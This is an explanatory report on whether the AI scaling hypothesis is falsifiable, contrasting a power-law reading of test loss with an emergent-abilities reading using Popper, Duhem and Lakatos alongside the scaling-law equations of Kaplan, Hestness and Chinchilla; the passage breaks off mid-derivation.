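# Is the scaling hypothesis for AI falsifiable? Testing the power-law and emergence readings

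## The scaling hypothesis and its two readings

The scaling hypothesis in AI holds that a model's cognitive ability grows with the amount of computation used to train it. Supporters expect larger training runs to keep producing more capable systems without fundamentally new ideas about how to build a mind. Critics reply that ability depends more on the design of the algorithm than on brute-force learning, and that some of the celebrated breakthroughs are artefacts of bad testing. In the philosophy of science paper *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) argue that the name covers two claims. On the weak reading, a model's prediction error falls as a power law as training computation grows. On the strong reading, new cognitive abilities emerge sharply and without warning as the error falls. They conclude that observations could refute the weak reading but not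 the strong one in its present form.

### Training, loss and compute

A language model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given the beginning of a text, it returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Training sets the parameters, which start out random. The model makes a prediction, a loss function scores it against the token that actually came next, and a learning algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the error slightly smaller. This loop repeats on more text. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because the text already contains the answers, so no human has to label it. Supervised learning uses the same loop with answers that people have chosen, such as labels for photographs.

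Rushing and Gomez-Lavin use the example phrase "the cat jumped on the", which might continue with "table". A model with random parameters and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives "table" a probability of about 1 in 50,000. After some training it might give 10%, and after more training 20%. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, so a probability of 100% gives a loss of zero. If "table" is the right token, the loss is about 10.8, 2.3 and 1.6 in the three cases.

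Test loss is the average of this number over text that the researchers kept out of the training data, since a model could reach a very low loss on its training text by memorising it. Even a perfect model would have some test loss, because the cat might just as well have jumped on the sofa, and the earlier words in the sentence don't determine which. The part of the loss that no model can remove is called the irreducible loss.

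In this literature, compute means the number of arithmetic operations used in training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates this at about six operations per parameter per training token: one multiplication and one addition to produce the prediction, and about four more operations to work out how to adjust the parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so by this estimate its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. A laboratory can raise compute by enlarging the model, training it on more text, or both.

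### What a power law is

A power law is a relation of the form *y = a·xᵏ*, with *a* and *k* constant. For example, the area of a square is a power law in the length of its side, with an exponent *k* of 2. Test loss falls as compute rises, so its exponent is negative. Kaplan and colleagues estimate it at about −0.05 for language models. Multiplying compute by ten, from any starting point, therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss requires multiplying compute by 2^20, or about a million.

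| Compute multiplied by | Loss multiplied by | Cut in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 11% |
| 100 | 0.79 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 29% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 50% |

Each further 11% reduction in loss therefore takes ten times as much compute as the last. Returns diminish steeply per unit of compute, but each tenfold increase still reduces the loss by the same proportion. The size of that proportion depends heavily on the exponent. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite values from −0.07 to −0.35 across vision, language and audio, and at −0.35 a little over seven times the compute would halve the loss.

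Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, log *L* = log *a* − 0.05 log *C*, where *L* is the loss and *C* the compute. This is why scaling plots have logarithmic axes. An engineer can train a few small models, draw a line through their losses and extend it to predict the loss of a larger model before training it. Laboratories routinely compare designs this way at small scale and expect the ranking to hold at large scale. If the relation stopped holding, the points would drift off the line.

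### Where the hypothesis came from

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a two-page essay by the machine learning researcher Richard Sutton, is the canonical statement of the historical argument. It claims that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge by a wide margin. Its first example is chess, where the program that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Twenty years later, search also succeeded in Go, in programs that learned by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision,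 neural networks that assume very little about images replaced hand-designed edge detectors.

Sutton argues that researchers plan as if the computation available to them were fixed, in which case human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a system. But the price of computation keeps falling exponentially, and within slightly more than the length of a typical project, knowledge-heavy systems have to compete with systems that use far more computation. Building in knowledge helps at first, but then progress levels off. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because the human-centred approach that researchers favoured eventually loses to one that relies on computation.

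Sutton's argument is much looser than the scaling hypothesis. He offers four success stories and a mechanism, but no curve or exponent, and he does not say which abilities will arrive. He also gives search the same importance as learning. A chess program's search uses computation during the game, whereas the power law described above concerns computation used in training. The essay does give a reason to favor compute over alternatives that look cleverer.

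The results of deep learning in the 2010s gave people more reason to make that bet. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin note that the basic methods of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, already existed in the 1980s. They became effective three decades later, when researchers had larger datasets and could run the arithmetic in parallel on graphics processors. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) collects dozens of results from this period under the label "blessings of scale". In one, video-game agents trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels one by one and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen. Gwern (as most people cite him) was advocating for the hypothesis and did not try to count the cases where scale failed to help, but the pattern appears in image generation, robotics and board games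 as well as in text.

He wrote the essay in response to GPT-3. The largest conventional language models had grown from 100 million parameters to 17 billion in about two years, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, the smallest with 125 million parameters, and found that the loss followed the earlier power law for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with little or no deviation. They also found that GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples placed in its input, with no further training, an ability that a loss curve does not show. In one test, models had to supply the last word of a passage. The researchers rewrote the test as fill-in-the-blank questions and put solved examples before each one, such as "Alice was friends with Bob. Alice went to visit her friend ____," with the answer "Bob." This format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost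 20% but raised GPT-3's by 10%, to 86.4%.

Based on the performance of earlier large models, Gwern had thought that the curve was already starting to bend, and that by 100 billion parameters further scaling might be hard to justify. GPT-3 was well past that size, and he could see no bend. He concluded that the old connectionist idea deserved belief, and that intelligence might be nothing more than simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience on a sufficient scale. He admitted that the argument had a gap, since he knew of no one who had predicted quantitatively that the new abilities would appear where they did, or who could say what a further fall in loss would bring.

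Gwern writes that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but this figure needs correcting. On a power law with an exponent near −0.05, halving the loss would take about a million times the compute, and GPT-3 had only 117 times as many parameters. The error probably comes from a change of units. The 3.3 is a logarithm to base 2, while the 1.73 comes from a formula that nearly matches that of Kaplan and colleagues, who use natural logarithms. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss is 2.3, so the fall is about a quarter. If anything, this makes his observation more striking, since the surprising abilities arrived with a much smaller improvement in prediction than he thought.

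### Why anyone connects loss with ability

The link between predicting text and thinking is not obvious, so Gwern argues for it by imagining what a model has to learn at each stage, this time measuring loss in bits per character. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits. Learning how often each letter and the space occur brings it down to about 5, and learning which words exist brings it to 3 or 4. Learning which words tend to appear together gets it below 3. At around 2 bits the model's sentences start to make sense, and somewhere between 1 and 2 its output sounds human for a few sentences at a time. People reach about 0.7. On Gwern's view, the remaining gap consists of everything the model still gets wrong about causes, physical objects, people's intentions and so on.

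His best example is a pronoun. Any reader notices when a story about Janelle calls her "he". Yet a model that always picked the right pronoun would beat one that picked at random by less than 0.02 bits per character. An ability that matters a lot to a reader can change the loss so little that the difference is barely visible on a graph, and the graph will not show which ability caused it.

The figures are rough, and the argument is a thought experiment. Gwern admits that it had never convinced him on its own, since a model might spend its entire capacity on surface facts and never learn the reasoning. The argument assumes that models predict unseen data better because they learn a model of the process that produced the data, which Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the compression hypothesis. Whether that is true is an empirical question. Without this assumption, or something like it, a falling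 loss curve is evidence only of better text prediction.

### The two readings

The weak reading is that test loss falls as a power law in training compute. Because it doesn't mention intelligence, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin find it easy to test but of little interest by itself. People care about loss curves because they expect models to become more capable as loss falls.

On the strong reading, new cognitive abilities emerge sharply and unpredictably as test loss falls. Jason Wei and colleagues proposed in 2022 that an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin think this definition is far too broad, because it would cover practically every ability of every animal, including human language, which children speak only after several years of effort. They therefore adopt two stricter conditions from Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo.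 An ability emerges sharply if it goes from almost undetectable to near its maximum with little in between, and unpredictably if it is hard to say in advance at what scale the jump will come. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, acknowledges that it is still contested whether such jumps exist.

Neither reading entails the other. Loss could follow a perfect power law indefinitely without the models gaining anything worth calling a cognitive ability, and abilities could appear suddenly even if loss followed some other curve.

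### Other uses of "weak" and "strong"

Other writing on the subject uses "strong" and "weak" with different meanings. Gwern's strong scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have a suitable architecture that they can apply fairly uniformly, they need only train ever larger networks for ever more sophisticated behaviour to emerge. He presents OpenAI as betting on this. His weak scaling hypothesis, which he attributes to Google-owned DeepMind as it was in 2020, is that compute matters a great deal but researchers must still find the right algorithms piece by piece, roughly as if rebuilding a mammalian brain one module at a time.

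Gwern's strong and weak versions are opposing views on how to build a general intelligence. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's versions concern what happens to a model's loss and abilities as compute increases. The two strong versions overlap because in both, abilities emerge with scale, but Gwern's does not require the jumps to be sharp. The two weak versions have almost nothing in common. A researcher at either laboratory could have accepted the power law for test loss without changing their view on whether the brain's modules needed inventing separately. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) uses "scale hypothesis", without "strong" or "weak", for the idea that abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably, which is close to Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's strong reading.

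In high-performance computing, strong scaling means that adding processors finishes a job faster, and weak scaling means that the job grows along with the number of processors. The rest of this report instead uses "weak" and "strong" as Rushing and Gomez-Lavin do.

### What "falsifiable" means

The idea of falsifiability comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted to know what separates science from pseudoscience. In the lecture *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (1957), Popper recalls that his friends in Vienna in 1919 admired the psychoanalytic theories of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler for explaining everything, which came to bother him. He imagines one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. Adler's theory explains both by feelings of inferiority, which make the first man need to prove that he dares to commit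 a crime and the second that he dares to attempt a rescue. Popper could think of no human behaviour that would have counted against the theory.

Albert Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that starlight passing near the sun would bend, so that stars close to the sun's edge would seem slightly out of place during an eclipse. Arthur Eddington's expedition of 1919 looked for the shift and found it. If there had been no shift, the theory would have been in serious trouble, and before Einstein everyone would have expected a result that contradicted his theory. Popper argued that a good theory rules out certain observations, and that the more it rules out, the better it is.

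A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it, whether or not anyone ever makes that observation. Such a claim need not be false. It may be very well supported, and in Popper's view only falsifiable claims can earn real support, by surviving tests they might have failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper* calls a theory with such a record highly corroborated; scientists may keep it as the best available until it fails a test or a better one comes along. Being falsifiable therefore counts somewhat in the weak reading's favor.

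An unfalsifiable claim may still be true. Popper did not doubt that Freud and Adler had seen some things correctly, but he objected that their clinical observations could not show it. Falsifiability also comes in degrees, since some theories make riskier predictions than others. A forecast that loss will fall by 11% with the next tenfold increase in compute is riskier than a forecast that loss will fall by some unspecified amount.

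Logically, one genuine counter-instance is enough to refute a universal law. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper accepted that an apparent counter-instance might come from a biased observation or a faulty measurement. Scientists often keep a theory despite some contrary evidence, and they are not always wrong to do so. Popper objected to reinterpreting a theory after a failed prediction just to save it. His remedy was for scientists to agree, before testing a theory, on which observations would refute it.

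## What each reading rules out

Scientists must settle what a claim is before they can agree in advance on what would refute it. The weak reading needs more care than its one-line definition suggests, because at least four increasingly exact claims go by that name. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that nobody could list the observations that would refute the strong reading.

### Four versions of the weak reading

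Suppose a laboratory trains one model with 1 unit of compute and another with 10, and measures test losses of 3.00 and 2.67. It is about to train a third model with 100 units.

The loosest version of the weak reading is that loss keeps falling as compute grows. Any result below 2.67, even 2.66, is compatible with this. Under the power-law version, each tenfold increase in compute must cut the loss by the same percentage. The first increase cut it by 11%, so the third model should finish near 2.38. A loss of 2.55 would improve on 2.67 but still contradict the power law, unless measurement error could explain the gap.

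A more exact version also states a range for the exponent. The first two models imply an exponent of about −0.05, which fits a claimed range of −0.04 to −0.06 but counts against a range of −0.1 to −0.35 even before the third run begins. The most exact version predicts that a named model, trained on a given text with a given amount of compute, will finish with a loss between 2.36 and 2.40.

| Version | A result that would contradict it |
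|---|---|
| Loss keeps falling | The third model's loss is 2.67 or higher |
| Loss falls as a power law | The third model's loss is 2.55, well off the straight line |
| The exponent lies between −0.1 and −0.35 | The losses lie on a straight line with an exponent of −0.05 |
| The third run will finish between 2.36 and 2.40 | The third model's loss is 2.42 |

A failed forecast does not rule out the looser versions of the hypothesis. If the third model finishes at a loss of 2.42, the laboratory can refit its line with an exponent of −0.047 and reasonably say that loss still follows a power law. If the power law fails too, loss may still be falling. A supporter of the weak reading can therefore keep moving to a looser version without ever admitting that the weak reading was wrong, unless somebody wrote down beforehand which version was being tested.

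Both of the looser versions also need a limit. A pure power law predicts that loss will get arbitrarily close to zero with enough compute, which is impossible because some of the loss is irreducible. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their data but wrote that the curve must flatten eventually. So we already know, without running a test, that the power law is false as a claim about all amounts of compute. To make a claim worth testing, a researcher has to name the range of compute over which the line should stay straight, or add a constant for the irreducible loss. The constant is more realistic, but it gives the researcher one more number to adjust after seeing the results.

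Adjustable numbers matter because a flexible enough curve can fit any data. *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) makes this precise by arguing that a hypothesis is falsifiable in the short run when its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is finite. The VC dimension is roughly the largest number of observations for which a family of hypotheses can accommodate every possible outcome. Similarly, a straight line on logarithmic axes can pass through any two points but may miss a third. Counting the adjustable numbers is only a rough guide to flexibility. As Rushing and Gomez-Lavin mention in a footnote, the family of curves sin(*ωx*) has only one adjustable number, *ω*, but an infinite VC dimension, because a wave that oscillates fast enough can match any pattern of pluses and minuses at suitably chosen points. A scaling curve has a similar defect if its defenders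 may bend it wherever needed to fit the data.

### The exponent range

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin move between three of these versions. They first define the weak reading as the claim that test loss falls as training compute increases, and in the next sentence as the claim that the relation is a power law. When they argue that the claim is falsifiable, they include an exponent between −0.1 and −0.35, although they earlier gave the range as −0.07 to −0.35. Their example of a refutation is loss that stops falling, which would contradict even the loosest version.

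Kaplan and colleagues found a compute exponent of about −0.05 for language models, which is outside both ranges. With an exponent between −0.1 and −0.35, ten times the compute would cut the loss by between 21% and 55%, but the measured cut is 11%. So this version of the weak reading, taken literally, is falsifiable, and it had already failed four years before Rushing and Gomez-Lavin stated it. Their paper reprints the main graph from the Kaplan study.

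This is because the range describes how error falls as the number of training examples grows. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin take it from measurements by Hestness, Narang and colleagues in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). An exponent of −0.35 therefore means that halving the error takes about seven times the data, not seven times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues also report an exponent for data, −0.095, which falls inside the wider range and just outside the narrower one.

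A rough conversion brings the two papers' exponents closer together. For models that predict the next word, Hestness and colleagues found a data exponent of −0.066, and the best model size grew as about the 0.69 power of the amount of data. If compute is proportional to model size times data, it grows as the 1.69 power of the data, and the exponent for compute is −0.066/1.69, or about −0.04. This assumes that every model passes through its data the same number of times, so the second decimal place is unreliable. But the result is much closer to −0.05 than to any value in the range Rushing and Gomez-Lavin give.

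Their verdict that the weak reading is falsifiable still holds after the correction, but the claim should state the quantity on the horizontal axis, the measure of error and the kind of model. In the image classifiers of Hestness and colleagues, the exponent was −0.31 when the model had to name the right category with its first guess and −0.49 when it had five guesses, even though the models and training pictures were the same.

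### The argument against the strong reading

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin posted their paper in June 2024 as a conference manuscript of about 4,400 words, and they compress the central argument into a few sentences. Spelled out, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The strong reading does not specify which abilities will emerge, or at what loss or amount of compute.
2. If a larger model shows no new ability, a supporter can therefore answer that the ability will come with the next model, or that the testers looked for the wrong one.
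3. This answer is still available after any finite number of failures, so no set of observations contradicts the claim.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that including unpredictability in the definition of "emergent" leaves researchers little to test except the premise that ever larger models may lead to new abilities. They consider that premise empirically empty.

Building unpredictability into the definition of emergence also has the odd result that a correct forecast of a new ability does not support the strong reading. Suppose a laboratory announces that its next model will solve a kind of logic puzzle that defeats all smaller models, and the model does. If an ability is emergent only when nobody could have forecast it, the successful forecast shows that this ability was not emergent. If the forecast had failed, supporters of the strong reading could have said that emergence is unpredictable,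 so the failure would not have counted against it.

The gap between the two readings is easy to see in the questions and answers that Gwern included in his 2020 essay. To extrapolate the loss, he uses the formula

*L* = 2.57 × *C*^(−0.048),

where *C* is training compute in petaflop/s-days, a unit of about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. GPT-3 used 3,640 of these, which gives a loss of 1.73. For a hypothetical GPT-4 with a thousand times the compute, the formula gives 1.24, a further cut of 28%. Gwern then asks what abilities such an improvement would bring, and answers "I don't know." In December 2020 he added that almost no researcher had gone on record about what models with one, ten or a hundred trillion parameters would be able to do, or about the size at which missing abilities would appear.

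Gwern gives the figure of 1.24 on the condition that the curve continues for another three orders of magnitude, so it is not quite a forecast for a named run. If a model of that size had finished with a loss of 1.5, he could have said that the condition was not met. Anyone who asserted that the curve would continue would have made a claim that could fail, but no small change of wording would make "I don't know" falsifiable.

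Gwern also asks people who are certain that general AI is decades away what specific task and number would change their minds. This is fair, because "scaling will hit a wall" is as unfalsifiable as "something new will emerge" until somebody says where the wall is.

### The general thesis and its instances

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin are right about the strong reading as a general thesis, but their argument does not apply to claims about particular abilities. A predicted sharp jump is about as easy to refute as a power law if the prediction specifies the ability, the test and the scale. For example, someone might claim that models trained with fewer than 10²⁴ operations will get under 10% of three-digit multiplications right, while models trained with more than 10²⁵ will get over 90%. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations that scores 50% would contradict this claim, as would a model trained with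 fewer than 10²⁴ that scores 40%.

Claims of unpredictability can also be tested, since a successful prediction would refute them. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed existing data on whether small models' scores on a task predict the scores of larger ones, and found predictable scaling in 39% of cases. This contradicts any claim that performance on tasks is never predictable from scale. The remaining cases give the strong reading little support, however, because a task can be unpredictable without an ability suddenly appearing. Performance on some tasks, for example, gets worse with scale. Lourie and colleagues also found that seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setting could change the scaling behaviour completely, so a claim of unpredictability should name the setting as well as the ability.

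Critics of emergence already treat such claims as refutable. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that some apparent jumps are a mirage produced by the choice of metric, and they report that the jump in the GPT models' arithmetic disappears under a different one. If they are right, they have refuted one claim of emergence. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite this work approvingly a paragraph after calling the strong reading a poor candidate for falsification. These positions are hard to reconcile unless one separates the general thesis from its instances. Schaeffer and his colleagues can show that arithmetic did not emerge in the GPT models, but not that nothing will ever emerge in any model, so a supporter of the general thesis can concede arithmetic and wait for another example.

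Popper described this asymmetry in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). One counterexample refutes a universal law, but nothing can refute the existential statement "somewhere there is a machine that runs forever", because nobody can search everywhere for all time. Finding the machine would confirm it. Popper counted unbounded existential statements as non-empirical when they stand alone. Adding a boundary, as in "there is such a machine in this room", makes the statement testable.

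The general thesis, that some larger model will have some new and unforeseeable ability, is an unbounded existential statement, so no number of failed models can refute it. A bound would help here too, as in the claim that "a model trained with at most 10²⁷ operations will pass one of these fifty tests, all of which current models fail." Enough training runs could show that claim to be false.

The thesis that some ability is unpredictable is even harder to test than Popper's example, the claim that a perpetual motion machine exists. Neither can be refuted, because failing to find an instance doesn't show that there isn't one. Finding a perpetual motion machine would at least confirm that claim. But the unpredictability thesis says that there is an ability that every forecasting method fails to predict, so to confirm it, one has to show that no possible method could have forecast the ability,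 including methods that nobody has invented. Somebody may find one next year that would have worked on the old data.

A weaker version of the claim is that nobody forecast a given ability before it appeared, which anyone can check against the historical record. Gwern's remarks about GPT-3 are of this kind. They describe what forecasters had managed to predict by 2020, so drawing a conclusion about neural networks themselves takes a further argument.

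Supporters could also make the thesis universal by claiming that every new cognitive ability appears sharply and unpredictably. One ability that improved gradually would refute this claim, unless supporters replied that gradual abilities are not emergent and so do not count. The universal version is therefore falsifiable only if researchers identify emergent abilities by something other than their sharpness. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin make sharpness part of the definition, which causes much of the trouble they find with the strong reading.

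Evidence still bears on the general thesis. If laboratories increased compute ten thousandfold and found nothing new, most people would rightly lose confidence in the thesis, even though no observation had strictly contradicted it.

### Emergence in cognitive science

Psychologists and neuroscientists also speak of emergent abilities, generally without being accused of untestable theorising. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin compare the strong reading with the cognitive scientist James McClelland's 2010 paper *Emergence in Cognitive Science*, where a property is emergent if a whole has it and none of the parts does. As they describe his view, knowledge of words and rules, and the capacity to make decisions, emerge in this way from many simple processing units. A rival tradition, which they associate with the philosopher Jerry Fodor, explains the same abilities by symbol manipulation.

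Cognitive scientists start with an ability that people plainly have and ask what produces it, whereas researchers following the strong reading start with a training method and wait to see which abilities appear. Cognitive scientists may expect sudden changes during development, but their theory doesn't include the claim that these changes are unpredictable. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin conclude that both the emergentist and the symbolic account are falsifiable in principle, and that cognitive science has spent about three decades testing them.

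Despite this difference, emergence claims about AI can still be tested. McClelland was explaining a known ability rather than forecasting an unknown one, and AI researchers can do the same. They can propose that an ability a model already has arises from simpler parts of the network, then test the proposal by changing those parts. This would be an emergence claim in McClelland's sense, and it could fail. It would not depend on whether anyone had predicted the ability, so the result would not bear on the strong reading.

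*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) helps explain why AI researchers so often encounter abilities in this order. In confirmatory research, scientists derive a prediction and then test it. In exploratory research, they start from something that works, vary it and see what happens. Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks that exploration dominates in AI, so most successes come from experiments that weren't designed to confirm a prediction. He counts scaling laws among the few exceptions, because they let researchers estimate a model's final loss before starting a large training run. He does not claim that the laws also predict which new abilities will come with that loss.

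### Duhem and the assumptions behind a forecast

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin write that the weak reading is easy to falsify, since test loss either fits the power law or does not. The physicist Pierre Duhem would have disagreed, because he argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that physicists never test a hypothesis by itself. To derive a prediction, they also need auxiliary assumptions, for example about their instruments. If the hypothesis *H* and the assumptions *A*₁ to *A*ₙ together imply an observation *O*, and *O* does not occur, then at least one of *H*, *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ is false, but the failed prediction does not show which.

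Kaplan and colleagues state several such assumptions. Their compute law applies to a model of the best size for its compute, trained on a large enough dataset with a small enough batch (the amount of text the model processes between parameter updates). The power law's constant also depends on the vocabulary and on how researchers split the text into tokens. When a model misses its forecast, a laboratory can therefore suspect the model size, the data, the batch, the tokens or a programming error before it suspects the power law.

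When Hestness and colleagues found that their language models drifted off the power-law trend on larger training sets, they searched for better training settings. Larger batches and higher learning rates, which make each parameter adjustment bigger, closed a significant part of the gap. The tuned word models ended up on the trend line or just above it, and the researchers inferred that a longer search would probably bring a model onto it. This response was sensible and largely successful, but a researcher who always responded to a miss this way, with no limit on the search, could never discover that the power law was wrong.

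Duhem's argument is a reason to doubt the word "easily" in Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's verdict. A missed forecast counts against the power law only to the extent that the laboratory has independent reasons to trust the forecast's other assumptions, so checks on batch size, data and the rest belong in the test plan before the run starts.

Testing claims about particular abilities also requires assumptions, some of which are harder to check. The tester has to assume that the prompt gives the model a fair chance to show what it can do. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, GPT-3's published arithmetic scores greatly understated its ability because of the way its input system broke numbers into tokens. Writing the numbers with commas markedly improved its addition of five-digit numbers. A critic who had predicted that GPT-3 would be unable to add such numbers might have wrongly taken the published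 scores as confirmation. Gwern argues more generally that a model's output can show that it knows something but not that it doesn't. A forecast that an ability will be absent at some scale is therefore easier to refute than a forecast that it will be present.

### Lakatos and the scaling programme

Duhem's problem leaves scientists to choose what to blame for a failed prediction, and the philosopher Imre Lakatos wanted to know when they choose well. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), he argued that scientists work within programmes that last for decades. Each programme has a hard core of claims that its members decide not to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. Lakatos did not object to these adjustments, since every successful theory has needed such protection at some time. He called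 a programme progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures after the event.

Scaling fits this description well. The core is the scaling hypothesis. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic, describes a bolder version, that artificial general intelligence might arise from larger scale without fundamental new innovation. The word "might" makes that version impossible for any observation to contradict. The belt contains the value of the exponent, the best balance between parameters and data, the choice of architecture and the metrics. Researchers revise all of these without feeling that they have abandoned scaling.

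By Lakatos's standard, the work on loss looks progressive. The power law fitted to small models predicted the loss of much larger ones, and GPT-3's loss came close to the prediction. In 2022, DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study revised the protective belt by changing the recommended balance between parameters and data. This led to a new prediction, that a smaller model trained on more text would beat a larger one trained with the same compute, and that prediction came true.

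The record on ability is harder to judge, partly because the core is vague. Nguyen argues that notions of intelligence in AI are interpretive lenses that emphasise different kinds of performance, rather than the hard core of a unified programme in Lakatos's sense. If he is right, two supporters of scaling may share a slogan but disagree about which abilities would vindicate it, and each can choose those abilities after seeing the results. A programme can survive with a vague core for some time, but its members will have difficulty telling whether a result supports their original claim or a revised one.

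Lakatos is more lenient toward the scaling hypothesis than Popper is. He lets a supporter keep believing it after a failed forecast or a disappointing model, as long as the research programme keeps producing predictions that hold. This leniency does little for the strong reading, because Lakatos still requires successful predictions of new facts, and a supporter who defines emergent abilities as unpredictable can't consistently make such predictions.

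## Testing the power law

A laboratory can test the weak reading by using small training runs to predict the loss of a large one and recording the prediction before training the large model. This is a harder test than drawing a curve through finished runs, which anyone can do.

### From small runs to a forecast

The laboratory first chooses a model family and a body of text, and sets aside part of the text to measure test loss. The training text should contain no copies of the test text, which is partly why Brown and colleagues removed near-duplicate documents from GPT-3's data.

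The small runs come next, and they should span several orders of magnitude of compute. Runs whose compute differs by only a factor of two give a poor estimate of the slope, because their losses differ by about 3%. Hestness and colleagues varied the amount of data rather than compute. They shuffled a training set, trained models on 0.1% of it, then 0.2%, 0.4% and so on, and scored every model on the same held-out examples.

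Each small model also needs tuning. If engineers tune the small models well and the larger ones badly, the line will be too flat, and the opposite mistake makes it too steep. For each larger slice of data, Hestness and colleagues guessed the best model size from the previous slice. They then trained a set of models around that size, usually with various batch sizes and learning rates, and kept the best. The project took about 50 years of graphics-processor time.

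The laboratory then fits a curve and extends it to the compute of the planned run. The forecast needs an error band that covers the variation between repeated runs and the uncertainty in the fitted numbers. If the exponent is −0.048 ± 0.002, for example, the predicted loss after a thousandfold increase in compute is uncertain by about 1.4% in either direction. This band assumes that the laboratory has chosen the right equation, which is usually more doubtful than the fitted numbers.

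Finally, the laboratory trains the large model by the same recipe and compares the result with the band. If the laboratory switches to better data halfway through, a result inside or outside the band is only weak evidence about the curve.

### Equations for the loss

The simplest equation is the pure power law:

*L* = *a* · *C*^(−*k*)

Here *L* is the test loss and *C* the training compute. The constant *a* is the loss at one unit of compute, and *k* sets how fast the loss falls. A second equation adds the irreducible loss, *E*:

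*L* = *E* + *a* · *C*^(−*k*)

Now only the reducible loss, the part above *E*, follows a power law, and *a* is its value at one unit of compute. The loss forms a straight line on logarithmic axes only after *E* is subtracted.

A law without *E* must eventually fail, because its predicted loss falls below any floor above zero. For text, the floor is the entropy, the average surprise left to a reader who knew the true probability of every next word. The line for GPT-3, 2.57 · *C*^(−0.048), gives a loss below 1 beyond about 350 million petaflop/s-days, or about 95,000 times GPT-3's compute. If the floor were 1, the formula would have to fail before then, however well it fits smaller runs.

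Kaplan and colleagues estimated where their own compute law would break down. According to their fits, compute-efficient training needs data to grow only as about the 0.26 power of compute. When data is the bottleneck, loss falls as the −0.095 power of data, or roughly the −0.03 power of compute. Their compute law has loss falling faster, as the −0.05 power, so it eventually predicts a lower loss than the data can support. The two curves cross at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a loss of 1.7, though they warn that these estimates could be off by a factor of ten either way. GPT-3 came close, with 3,640 petaflop/s-days and a loss of about 1.73. Kaplan and colleagues also conjectured that 1.7 might be roughly the entropy of language per token. A model that scored well below 1.7 on the same text, split into the same tokens, would refute this conjecture.

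The third equation comes from the Chinchilla study. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, separated the effects of model size and data:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The term *A*/*N*^*α* is the loss from the model being too small, and *B*/*D*^*β* is the loss from training on too little text. The constants *A* and *B* set the size of each term, and the exponents *α* and *β* set how quickly each shrinks as *N* or *D* grows.

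*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives a version of this equation for C4, a public collection of web text. After conversion from logarithms, its constants are *E* = 1.869, *A* = 521, *B* = 1,488 and *α* = *β* = 0.353. For a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the equation gives

1.869 + 0.078 + 0.077 = 2.024.

On this fit, less than 8% of the loss is still reducible through training. A forecast that misses by 1% of the total loss, or 0.02, therefore misses by 13% of the reducible part. Reporting errors as a percentage of total loss makes forecasts look better than they are.

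Hoffmann's equation leads back to a law in compute alone. Since compute is about 6*ND*, one can replace *D* with *C*/(6*N*) and look for the *N* that gives the lowest loss. At that point *αA*/*N*^*α* equals *βB*/*D*^*β*, so shifting a little compute from parameters to tokens, or back, gains nothing. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, sets out the result:

*L* = *E* + *K* · *C*^(−*κ*), with *κ* = *αβ*/(*α* + *β*)

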